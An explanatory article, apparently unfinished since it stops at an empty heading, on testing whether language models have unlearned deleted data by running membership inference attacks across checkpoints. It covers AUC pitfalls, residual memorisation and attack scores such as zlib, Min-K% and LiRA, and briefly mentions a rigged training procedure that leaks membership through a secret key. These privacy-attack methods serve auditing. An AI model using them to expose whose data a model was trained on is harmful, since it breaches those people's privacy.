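# Evaluating approximate unlearning in large language models by membership attacks on successive checkpoints

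## Background: approximate unlearning and membership inference

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Much of the motivation comes from privacy and copyright law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, lets people demand the erasure of their data in certain circumstances. The sure way to comply is to retrain the model without the data, but that is often too expensive, so researchers have devised approximate methods that adjust the existing model without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone. A common way to test these methods is a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

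### A model, a collection of articles and a deletion request

In a typical case, described in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained LLaMA-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on BBC news articles from after August 2023, which were not in its original training data. They then randomly selected 33.7% of the articles for removal. A publisher might, for example, withdraw permission for those articles. Erasing the files is easy and keeps them out of future training, but Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that this does not settle whether the existing model still reflects them. Article 17 does not define a way to test a model for that either.

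Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller collection of texts. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of texts, and an epoch is one full pass through the collection. Wang and colleagues ran five epochs and saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps.

A language model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

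L(θ; z) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

Here z is the text, T is its number of tokens, and θ is the checkpoint's weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L). A model that gives every token in the text a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction. According to Wang and colleagues, most of a language model's training text has a perplexity of roughly 10 to 30, and unseen text tends to have a higher perplexity.

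Fine-tuning on a collection of BBC articles lowers the loss on those articles. It usually also lowers the loss on other BBC articles, though by less, because the model learns the house style and the news of the period as well as the exact wording. Evaluators therefore use three separate sets of text. The forget set contains the training texts whose influence should be removed, the retain set contains the training texts the model should still know, and the holdout set contains texts not used in fine-tuning, for comparison. In the BBC case, the articles were split into short sequences, with 2,611 to forget, 5,142 to retain, and a separate holdout set.

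### Exact retraining and its cheaper substitutes

Exact retraining repeats the fine-tuning from the same starting point without the forget set. Write θ₀ for the pretrained model, A for the fine-tuning procedure, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Then:

fine-tuned model = A(θ₀, F ∪ R)

retrained model = A(θ₀, R)

The retrained model is the reference for successful deletion because its fine-tuning data excluded F. This guarantee covers only fine-tuning, so if the base model's pretraining data included a text from F, the retrained model may still carry traces of it.

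In the BBC case, retraining means a few more epochs, which a research group can afford once. A company that receives deletion requests every week would have to retrain every week, and retraining to remove pretraining data costs far more. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Some designs make exact removal cheaper, such as training separate models on separate slices of the data and retraining only the model whose slice a request affects. Developers have to plan for these designs before training, though, and Hayes and colleagues expect them to be very hard to apply to models that are already costly to train and run.

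Approximate unlearning instead starts from the fine-tuned model and changes it to resemble the retrained one. The crudest method is to continue fine-tuning on the retain set alone. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned from data it is no longer trained on. Wang and colleagues use this method as the lower baseline in their comparison of methods.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, in the hope of roughly undoing the original training. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this worked on chosen passages with little or no harm to the general ability of larger models. However, on a benchmark of invented author biographies, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the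 model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They attribute this to the updates staying equally strong even after a text has become improbable.

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training on human preferences so that it needs only examples of unwanted output. In effect, it multiplies each text's contribution to the gradient-ascent update by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the probability the current model gives the text divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is an adjustable constant. This factor starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the text becomes improbable, so texts the model has already unlearned contribute little to later updates.

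*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model (the student) against the frozen original (the teacher). Training alternates between passes that move the student's output probabilities towards the teacher's on the retain set and passes that move them away from the teacher's on the forget set. A variant saves a checkpoint after every epoch, then returns to the one whose error on the forget set is closest to the final checkpoint's error on similar held-out data.

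It is hard to tell from the weights whether any of these methods has produced something close to the retrained model. Hayes and colleagues note that two training runs on the same data can end at quite different weights, and two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Similar weights would not show that unlearning had worked, either. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no overlap can produce arbitrarily similar weights. Evaluators therefore mostly compare the models' outputs, and membership inference is the standard way to do so.

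### Membership inference, ROC curves and AUC

The simplest membership inference attack uses only the loss. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so a text with a low loss is more likely to be a member of the training data. The attacker sets a threshold and classifies every text with a loss below it as a member. More generally, an attack gives each text an attack score, which should be higher for texts the model trained on. For the loss attack, this score is the negative loss. Stronger scores correct for how hard each text is to predict.

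An evaluator can test unlearning with a membership inference attack, treating the forget set as the members and the holdout set as the non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, related the difference between an attack's true and false positive rates to overfitting, the gap between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on training data. They considered an attack that calls an example a non-member with a probability proportional to its loss, and proved that for this attack the difference equals the overfitting gap divided by the largest possible loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to language models, whose loss has no upper limit, but it shows that loss-based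 attacks exploit overfitting. They also proved that overfitting is not necessary for a leak. A rigged training procedure can produce models that generalise nearly as well as they would without the rigging, yet let anyone who holds a secret key tell which examples were in the training data.

A strict threshold flags few texts of either kind and a lax one flags many of both. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It has an equivalent definition that is easier to work with. Draw one member and one non-member at random; the AUC is the probability that the member has the higher score, with ties counting half:

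AUC = P(s(member) > s(non-member)) + ½ · P(s(member) = s(non-member))

Suppose three forget-set texts have losses of 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0, and three holdout texts have losses of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.3. The texts at 2.1 and 2.4 each have a lower loss than all three holdout texts, and the text at 3.0 has a lower loss than only the one at 3.3. The attack therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 7/9, or about 0.78. An attack that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC far below 0.5 is no better for privacy than one far above it, because the forget-set texts then stand out by their unusually high losses.

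The AUC is an average over all pairs, so it can hide the individuals whom deletion should protect. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows this on an image classifier. The loss attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, which suggests a real leak. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Nearly all its advantage over guessing came from recognising non-members. The reverse case is worse for privacy. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet it completely exposes the people it identifies.

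For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that false positive rate, the loss attack on their classifier had a true positive rate of 0%. Wang and colleagues prefer the full AUC for checking deletion when the members are retained texts, because a high true positive rate may then only mean that the attack recognises many retained texts, and the worst-deleted text may go unnoticed. This objection mostly doesn't apply when the members come from the forget set, so the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is then worth reporting alongside the AUC.

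### Residual memorisation

What an evaluator would really like to know is how much of a specific text remains in the model. The natural yardstick is a counterfactual: the same model, had its training left that text out. Wang and colleagues cite a definition of this kind by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, who measures the memorisation of a training example by the expected drop in accuracy on it when training excludes it. For a deletion request the retrained model supplies the counterfactual, and residual memorisation is whatever the unlearned model still carries of a text beyond what the retrained model would show. In terms of loss:

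residual memorisation of z = L(retrained model; z) − L(unlearned model; z)

An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves out. On a forget-set article about an election, the pretrained model has a loss of 3.1, the fine-tuned model 2.0 and the retrained model 2.7. The retrained model never trained on the article, but it learned the candidates' names and the result from retained articles about the same election. The drop from 3.1 to 2.7 therefore reflects general knowledge of the topic and of BBC prose. Successful deletion leaves this knowledge in place, so a model that has forgotten the article may still be able to report who won. If an unlearning method raises the loss to 2.3, residual memorisation is 2.7 − 2.3 = 0.4.

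If the method overshoots and the loss climbs to 3.5, the difference turns negative. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that for privacy, the error on the forget set should match the error after retraining, because unusually poor performance on a text can reveal that someone had it removed. For other purposes, such as removing a harmful bias, they want the error as high as possible. Hayes and colleagues call the overshoot over-unlearning. They also caution that two models trained without a given text will differ in their loss on it by chance, for instance because they saw the training data in a different order. A reliable estimate for a single text therefore requires several retrained models.

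An evaluator without a retrained model cannot compute the difference. A forget set, a holdout set and a series of checkpoints are much easier to obtain, so evaluators use the attack's AUC instead. But residual memorisation compares one text under two models, whereas the AUC compares two groups of texts under one model. Gulati and Wunder accept an AUC near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting only if the comparison texts behave as the deleted ones would after a valid deletion, and they note that evaluators rarely check this. The inference at issue is that the model has forgotten the texts because the attack's AUC for separating the forget set from the holdout set falls across checkpoints, say from 0.85 to 0.70 and finally to 0.52.

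## What the AUC compares at each checkpoint

A fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.52 points to forgetting only if the AUC compares forget-set texts with holdout texts. Papers on unlearning report attack AUCs for at least two other comparisons, and under one of them the same fall would mean that unlearning was failing. Earlier evaluations also differed in what they compared. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports that some evaluators trained a classifier to tell a model's training examples from its test examples, and counted unlearning as ideal if the classifier labelled every deleted example as unseen, while others trained a classifier to tell original models from retrained ones and applied it to the unlearned model.

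### Forget set against holdout set

The most common comparison uses one model and two sets of text. Draw a text f from the forget set and a text h from the holdout set at random, and let θ be the checkpoint under test:

forget-against-holdout AUC = P(L(θ; f) < L(θ; h))

Ties count half, here and in the formulas below. A retrained model has trained on neither set, so its AUC is close to 0.5 if the two sets are otherwise alike. The target for the unlearned model is therefore also 0.5. Gulati and Wunder use this comparison, dividing each text's loss by its loss under the pretrained model, and accept AUCs from 0.45 to 0.55. They set that range before their main runs as a practical tolerance and caution that it is not a statistical test of equivalence.

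### Retain set against forget set

Another comparison keeps the single model but replaces the holdout set with the retain set. With r a random retained text:

retain-against-forget AUC = P(L(θ; r) < L(θ; f))

The fine-tuned model trained on both the forget set and the retained texts, so this AUC starts near 0.5. Deletion should raise it, and a high value is the goal, because the model should lose what it learned from the forget set but keep what it learned from the retained texts.

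Wang and colleagues use this comparison in a test they call binary unlearning inference. A verifier receives the training data, the original model and a model retrained without some of the data, and must identify the removed examples. Because exact retraining has certainly removed them, a high AUC shows that the attack works. An evaluator who ran the same comparison on an approximately unlearned model would take a high AUC as a sign that the method had separated the forget set from the retain set.

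How high the AUC should be after complete deletion depends on the model. Wang and colleagues ran their attack on exactly retrained models for four datasets, so deletion was complete in each case. The AUC (with the original model's test accuracy in parentheses) was 0.91 on CIFAR-100 (72%), 0.71 on CINIC-10 (86%), 0.67 on CIFAR-10 (94%) and 0.60 on Purchase, a tabular dataset (95%). A model that generalises well does almost as well on unseen examples as on its training data, so the removed examples hardly stand out. An AUC of 0.60 can therefore accompany complete deletion, but confirming this requires a retrained model for the same data.

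Papers also disagree about what the AUC means. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, runs an attack with retained data as members and forget data as non-members, but treats separation between the two as a privacy risk. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses predictions from before and after unlearning to sort examples into forget, retain and unseen groups, so it does not have to choose which two to compare. Its experiments found that unlearning can make retained examples easier to identify. A forget-against-holdout AUC cannot measure this effect because it involves no retained texts.

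### One text under unlearned and retrained models

It is also possible to hold the text fixed and vary the model. Let θᵤ be a random model that trained on text z and then unlearned it, and θᵣ a random model that never trained on z. The randomness comes from repeating the runs with, for example, a different order of training data:

unlearned-against-retrained AUC for z = P(L(θᵤ; z) < L(θᵣ; z))

The target is again 0.5, but this AUC is calculated for a single text. Of the three AUCs, it is the closest to residual memorisation, because both compare the same text under the same two kinds of model.

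Hayes and colleagues tested this task on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it 20 times with 300 extra texts and 20 times without, and ran unlearning on 100 of the extra texts at a time. The attacker then guessed from a text's loss whether the model had unlearned it or had never trained on it. They report accuracy instead of AUC, but the goal of unlearning is still to bring the attack to chance level. Their formal definition is slightly different. It gives the attacker one unlearned model and a text from either the forget set or unseen data, which is closer to the forget-against-holdout comparison.

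The difference matters because unlearning one group of texts also shifts the losses of other texts, so a text that neither model trained on can have different losses under the unlearned and retrained models. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests privacy and closeness to retraining separately. The privacy test compares unlearned examples with never-trained examples, both under models that have gone through unlearning, because an outsider sees only the released model. The retraining test compares unlearned examples under unlearned models with never-trained examples under models that have not gone through unlearning. For one method, which prunes small weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set, the attack on CIFAR-10 images was 54.4% accurate in the privacy test and 81.1% accurate in the retraining test.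 The method hid the deleted images fairly well but did not produce a model close to the retrained one.

### A worked example

The losses in this table are invented. Each row has four forget-set texts and four holdout texts, so each AUC is a fraction of the 16 forget-holdout pairs.

| Checkpoint | Forget-set losses | Holdout losses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 2.0, 2.6, 2.8, 3.4 | 0.50 |
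| After fine-tuning | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.3 | 1.7, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Clean forgetting | 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9 | 1.7, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Over-unlearned | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 1.7, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 | 0.00 |
| Ruined model | 9.0, 9.3, 9.6, 9.9 | 8.9, 9.4, 9.5, 10.0 | 0.50 |
| Clean forgetting, mismatched holdout | 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9 | 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5 | 0.81 |

After fine-tuning, the forget-set text has the lower loss in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. After clean forgetting, every forget-set text has the loss a retrained model would give it. These losses, 1.8 to 2.9, are still below the original 2.1 to 3.3 because the model keeps what it learned about the collection in general.

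Three of the rows have an AUC of 0.50, for different reasons. Before fine-tuning, the model has not trained on the texts. After clean forgetting, it has lost what it learned from them specifically. The ruined model predicts all text so badly that nothing distinguishes the two sets. A loss above 9 corresponds to a perplexity of more than 8,000. In practice, Gulati and Wunder found gradient-ascent settings with an average AUC inside their acceptance band, even though perplexity on retained texts was at least 12 times that of the fine-tuned model.

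The two rows at 0.81 are just as different. After fine-tuning, the AUC reflects memorisation. In the last row, every forget-set text has exactly the loss it should have, but the evaluator has picked holdout texts that are harder to predict. Some evaluators allow for this by replacing the target of 0.5 with the retrained model's AUC. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) does so with a measure called PrivLeak:

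PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Strongly positive values indicate under-unlearning and strongly negative values over-unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) normalises its AUC against the retrained model in the same way. In the last row both AUCs are 0.81, so PrivLeak is correctly 0. However, with a retrained AUC of 0.81, PrivLeak can fall to −1 but cannot rise above 0.23, so equal distances from zero do not mean equally serious failures.

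If we add retained texts to the example, we can compute a retain-against-forget AUC, which together with the forget-against-holdout AUC distinguishes all four models. Suppose four retained texts have losses of 1.3, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.2 under every model from fine-tuning onwards except the ruined one, where their losses are 9.1, 9.2, 9.7 and 9.8. The retain-against-forget AUC is then 0.50 after fine-tuning, 0.81 after clean forgetting, 1.00 for the over-unlearned model and 0.50 for the ruined one. The ruined model, which looked acceptable on the forget-against-holdout AUC, now scores well below the cleanly unlearned one. But the over-unlearned model scores highest, so an evaluator who picked the checkpoint with the highest retain-against-forget AUC would choose the wrong one.

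### Values below 0.5

An attacker who flags the texts with the highest losses can identify the over-unlearned model's whole forget set without a mistake. Whether an attack treats a high loss as a sign of unlearning depends on what it tests for. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who ignores unlearning from one who knows the unlearning algorithm. The first tests whether an example behaves more like a member or a non-member of the training data, and a text with an extremely high loss clearly looks like a non-member. The second tests whether the example behaves like one that the model trained on and then unlearned, or like one it never trained on, so the same loss reveals that the text was unlearned.

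The trace can also appear in the model's answers. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), the attacker sees only generated text and compares answers to forget-set questions with answers to similar questions about invented authors. The attack looks for several kinds of abnormal answer, including refusals. One unlearning method trained models to prefer replies like "I don't know" on the forget set, as a sign that the information was gone. These refusals marked the questions someone had wanted removed, and the attack detected the unlearning with an AUC of 0.61 on a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.73 at 3 billion and 0.88 at 8 billion.

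Some papers nevertheless treat a lower AUC as better without qualification. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) does this in its CIFAR-10 results, although it notes that 0.50 corresponds to random guessing. Taken literally, this rule would rank the over-unlearned model in the table as better than a model with clean forgetting.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, use a measure that counts an attacker who is reliably wrong as much as one who is reliably right. They take the difference between how often the attacker answers "forgotten" for forget-set examples and for unseen ones, average it over different ways of splitting the data, and then take the absolute value. They also point out that retraining does not necessarily produce the lowest attack score, which is another reason not to minimise it. In their experiments on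 CIFAR-10, the choice of measure drastically changed the ranking of methods. The approximate method that ranked best on their measure had an ordinary attack AUC of 0.76, further from chance than the 0.62 of a model that had unlearned nothing.

Across a series of checkpoints, the AUC's distance from 0.5 and whether it is above or below 0.5 therefore both matter. A run of gradient ascent that takes the AUC from 0.81 to 0 has to cross 0.5, whether or not the evaluator saves a checkpoint at that moment, so crossing 0.5 is weak evidence that the method works. At the crossing, the forget-set texts may all have losses close to those under the retrained model, or some losses may still be too low while others are already too high.

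### Rank order and the amount of forgetting

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the lowest forget-set loss in the fine-tuned model rose from 1.2 to 1.6, the model would fit that text much less well, but the AUC would stay at 13/16 because the loss would still be lower than those of all four holdout texts. A further rise of only 0.2, to 1.8, would move it past the holdout text at 1.7 and lower the AUC to 12/16, or 0.75. With thousands of texts the steps become small, but the AUC still changes most where the two groups overlap and stops changing once they are fully apart. Forget-set losses of 4 and of 40 would both give an AUC of 0 against the holdout texts in the table.

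A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 therefore need not represent as much forgetting as a fall from 0.70 to 0.60, and neither shows what fraction of the memorisation has gone. Wang and colleagues make this objection to ranking measures for approximate unlearning: they take account of relative order, but not of how completely each example has been unlearned. They define a membership score s for each training example, from 1 (the model's response is fully fitted to it) to 0 (the response relies purely on generalisation). Completeness is 1 − s. To judge an unlearned model, they compare these scores with their targets using a weighted cross-entropy:

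BCE = −(1/n) · Σᵢ [wᵢ bᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

n is the number of examples, bᵢ is 1 for an example the model should retain and 0 for one it should forget, and the weight wᵢ corrects for forget sets usually being much smaller than retain sets. Lower values are better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two retained texts have scores of 0.8 and 0.9, and two forget-set texts have scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Both retained texts rank above both forget-set texts, so the retain-against-forget AUC is already at its maximum of 1.00, even though the model has kept most of what it learned from the texts it should forget. If further unlearning lowers the forget-set scores to 0.05 and 0.1, the AUC stays at 1.00, while the cross-entropy, with all weights set to 1, falls from 0.61 to 0.12.

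Nobody can observe s directly, so Wang and colleagues substitute an attack's estimate of it. This is a reasonable proxy only if the estimate is accurate and on the same scale. Raw losses and likelihood ratios are not on a scale from 0 to 1, which is why Wang and colleagues use a rank correlation when they check how well various attacks estimate s. The scale also ends at pure generalisation, so a forget-set text whose loss has risen far above that of unseen texts would still score about 0, and by the cross-entropy it would be a complete success. (Wang and colleagues use "over-unlearning" to mean damage to retained texts, which the first term of the formula penalises.) The measure thus adds information about amounts, but it does not replace a two-sided comparison with holdout texts.

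### Exposed texts behind an average of 0.5

A few exposed texts barely move the AUC, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model still fits five of 100 forget-set texts so closely that their losses are lower than those of all the holdout texts, while the other 95 are indistinguishable from holdout texts. The AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Now suppose unlearning has also overshot on five of the other 95, raising their losses above those of all the holdout texts. The AUC becomes 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.50, which matches random guessing, even though ten texts are now exposed instead of five.

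The unlearned-against-retrained comparison can fail in the same way if the evaluator averages the raw AUCs across texts. A text with an AUC of 1 and another with an AUC of 0 are both fully exposed, but their mean is 0.5, the value expected when neither is exposed. Averaging each text's distance from 0.5 avoids this.

Naderloui and colleagues show how uneven the exposure can be. They used a standard membership attack to sort CIFAR-10 training images into vulnerable ones, which a model like the original memorised strongly, and protected ones, which the attack could hardly identify. They drew the images to unlearn from a pool that included 600 of each, then applied gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retained data. The attack's AUC was 0.52 on the protected images and 0.76 on the vulnerable ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified none of the protected images and 22.75%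 of the vulnerable ones. When they drew the images at random instead, the AUC was 0.56, which gives little indication of how exposed the vulnerable images are. They suspect the cause is averaging gradients over a batch, which makes the shared update too weak for the examples that the model memorised most.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, cite evidence that attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different subsets of examples. A second attack with the same AUC may therefore expose different people. Besides the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, they suggest a measure for cases such as copyright screening, where missing a member is worse than a false alarm. With the threshold set so that the attack catches, say, 99.9% of members, the measure is how many non-members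 it can still rule out.

There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Naderloui and colleagues also unlearned seven-token sequences from two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2 small, and identified up to 54% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. They did not select especially vulnerable sequences for this test, so the result shows a serious leak but not how much it varied between sequences. The attack required 60 additional models, and they doubt that such per-example tests are practical for production-scale language models.

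## Attack scores for a single text

The AUC depends on the score used to rank the texts. The examples so far used the loss, which takes one pass of the text through the checkpoint to compute. With a weak score, the AUC may be 0.5 even though a stronger score would still separate the forget set from the holdout set. The stronger scores compare a text's loss with an estimate of what the loss would have been without training on that text. They differ mainly in how they obtain this estimate, which can require anywhere from zero to hundreds of extra models.

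### Easy texts and memorised texts

A text's loss has two parts:

L(θ; z) = d(z) − m(θ; z)

Here d(z) is the text's difficulty, meaning its average loss under models trained the same way but without that text, and m is how much training on the text has lowered its loss. Only m reveals membership. If the evaluator can estimate d from retrained models, m for an unlearned checkpoint is the residual memorisation defined earlier.

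Suppose a routine share-price report from the holdout set has a loss of 1.9 because such reports are predictable. An unusual personal essay in the forget set has a loss of 2.6, down from 3.4 before the model trained on it. The loss attack ranks the report as the more likely member because its loss is lower. Subtracting each text's loss from its difficulty, meaning its loss without training on that text, gives 0 for the report and 0.8 for the essay, which correctly ranks the essay first. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, identify confusing easy non-members with members as the main weakness of a single loss threshold.

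If the forget and holdout sets are equally difficult on average, differences in difficulty between individual texts add noise and pull the AUC towards 0.5. An evaluator who uses raw loss may therefore conclude that a model has forgotten texts when the score was too noisy to show the memorisation.

### Scores that need only the checkpoint

The cheapest correction estimates difficulty with an ordinary compression program, zlib:

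zlib score = −L(θ; z) / (compressed size of z in bytes)

Repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict, so dividing by the zlib-compressed size partly offsets its low loss. The size depends only on the text, so the evaluator computes it once for the whole series of checkpoints. But zlib finds only repetition within the text, so a famous quotation compresses no better than an obscure sentence of the same length, although a language model predicts the quotation far more easily. Longer texts also look more like members, because L is an average per token while the compressed size is a total. The texts should therefore have similar lengths, or the evaluator should use the total loss.

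Min-K% leaves out the easy tokens instead. It takes the k% of tokens in the text to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, a set M, and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K% score = (1/|M|) · Σ_{t ∈ M} log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

The idea is that an unseen text probably contains a few tokens to which the model gives a low probability, such as a name or a figure, whereas training on a text makes even those tokens more probable. This focus on a few tokens is a drawback in an unlearning test, because a method that made only a few names improbable would lower the score sharply even if the model could still recite the rest of the text.

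Min-K%++ also allows for how predictable each position is. Before averaging over the lowest k%, it replaces each log-probability with

(log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions at that position. A token with a probability of 0.2 gets a value of about −2 if a single alternative has the other 0.8. It gets a positive value if the remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of alternatives. The calculation needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial services do not provide, though an evaluator who holds the checkpoints has them.

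Simpler scores can outperform more elaborate ones. In *OLMO-DETECT* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 15 attacks that need no labelled examples on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and length, and on date and quality where possible. Zlib was the best of the 15, with an AUC of 0.68 averaged over four model sizes and three stages of training, compared with 0.66 for Min-K%, 0.65 for perplexity and 0.56 for Min-K%++. Shi and colleagues suggest that the token-by-token normalisation in Min-K%++ removes part of the membership signal. None of the scores was robust to mismatched texts. On one collection of mathematical web pages, dropping the matching raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31.

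### Dividing by a reference model's loss

A reference model is one that did not train on the text. Its loss on the text is a direct estimate of difficulty:

ratio score = −L(θ; z) / L(reference; z)

In the example above, the essay has a ratio of 2.6/3.4 = 0.76 and the share-price report has a ratio of 1.9/1.9 = 1, so the essay correctly gets the higher score. The denominator stays fixed across checkpoints, so any change in a text's score comes from the checkpoint.

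The accuracy of the correction depends on the reference model. A retrained model would be the best reference, but an evaluator who had one could measure residual memorisation directly. The pretrained model is the usual substitute, and Gulati and Wunder use it for their normalised losses. It has not been fine-tuned on the texts, but it also lacks everything else that fine-tuning taught. For the election article from the background section, the drop in loss measured from the pretrained model is 1.1, of which 0.4 comes from general knowledge of the collection. Including this general knowledge does little harm if holdout articles benefit from it equally. But if fine-tuning taught the model more about the topics in the forget set than about those in the holdout articles, the ratio will count the extra knowledge as memorisation.

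### Early checkpoints as references

An early checkpoint of the same run is another possible reference, since it may have learned the general character of the data without yet memorising particular examples. Rita and colleagues tested a version of this idea on image classifiers. They did not score the target image itself at the early checkpoint. They scored its "neighbours", which were either the most similar images in the test set or variations that an image generator made from the target. The attack has four steps:

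1. Find or generate n neighbours of the target.
2. Score each neighbour under the early checkpoint.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores.
4. Score the target under the final model and see how far above μ it lies, in units of σ.

Neighbours have to be similar enough to the target to be about as hard to predict. If they are too similar, a model that has memorised the target will also score them like members, which hides the difference the attack relies on. Using an early checkpoint reduces this problem because the model has memorised less by then.

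On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack using generated neighbours and an early checkpoint identified 85% of members. An uncalibrated attack identified 23%, and LiRA, which needs many reference models, identified 97%. These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because Rita and colleagues gave the target images wrong labels to increase memorisation and chose the checkpoint and generator settings that made the attack most successful. They leave language models to future work.

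For a language model, the target text's own score at an early fine-tuning checkpoint would be a simpler denominator for the ratio, but it would bias comparisons between texts. Halfway through the first epoch, the model has already trained on about half of the forget set. Those texts would have lower reference losses than the others and would look less memorised, merely because they came up earlier. Scoring neighbours reduces this problem, and using the pretrained model avoids it. The early checkpoints of an unlearning run are also unsuitable, because they are the closest to the fine-tuned model and retain the most memorisation.

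### LiRA

A single reference model gives a text's typical loss but not how much that loss varies from one training run to another. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates both. The evaluator trains many shadow models, some on data that include the text and some on data that do not, and records the text's score s under each. The attack then fits a Gaussian to each group and compares how well the two explain the score under the model being tested:

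LiRA score = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

N is the Gaussian density, "in" refers to models trained on the text, and "out" refers to models trained without it. For classifiers, s is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, because this quantity is roughly Gaussian. For language models, evaluators can use the loss. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the true likelihood ratio detects at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate, but LiRA only approximates that ratio.

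Suppose the election article has an average loss of 2.0 under the "in" models and 2.7 under the "out" models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss under an unlearned checkpoint is 2.3, it is 3 standard deviations from the "in" mean and 4 from the "out" mean. The likelihood ratio is then exp(4²/2 − 3²/2) = exp(3.5), or about 33 to 1 in favour of membership. With standard deviations of 0.4, the same losses give a ratio of only about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence of membership.

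A cheaper offline version trains only "out" models, which the evaluator can reuse for any text they all excluded. It measures how surprising the score would be for a non-member:

offline LiRA score = Φ((s − μ_out) / σ_out)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and s must be a score that rises with memorisation, such as the negative loss.

Wang and colleagues say the offline version typically requires 128 shadow models and the full version 256. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra models help. They pretrained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Against a model with 140 million parameters, going from 1 to 8 reference models raised LiRA's AUC by a relative 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by a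 further 7.6%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, and the AUC never reached 0.7.

Repeated training on the same text makes that text easier for membership attacks to detect. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two epochs on half the data, instead of one epoch on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Fine-tuning often runs for several epochs on a small collection, so attacks tend to work better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data.

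*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that much of LiRA's apparent advantage disappears when developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting. Its scores still ranked examples usefully, but the few examples with the most extreme scores changed from run to run. This affects the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which depends on those few examples, more than it affects the AUC, which uses the whole ranking.

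### RMIA

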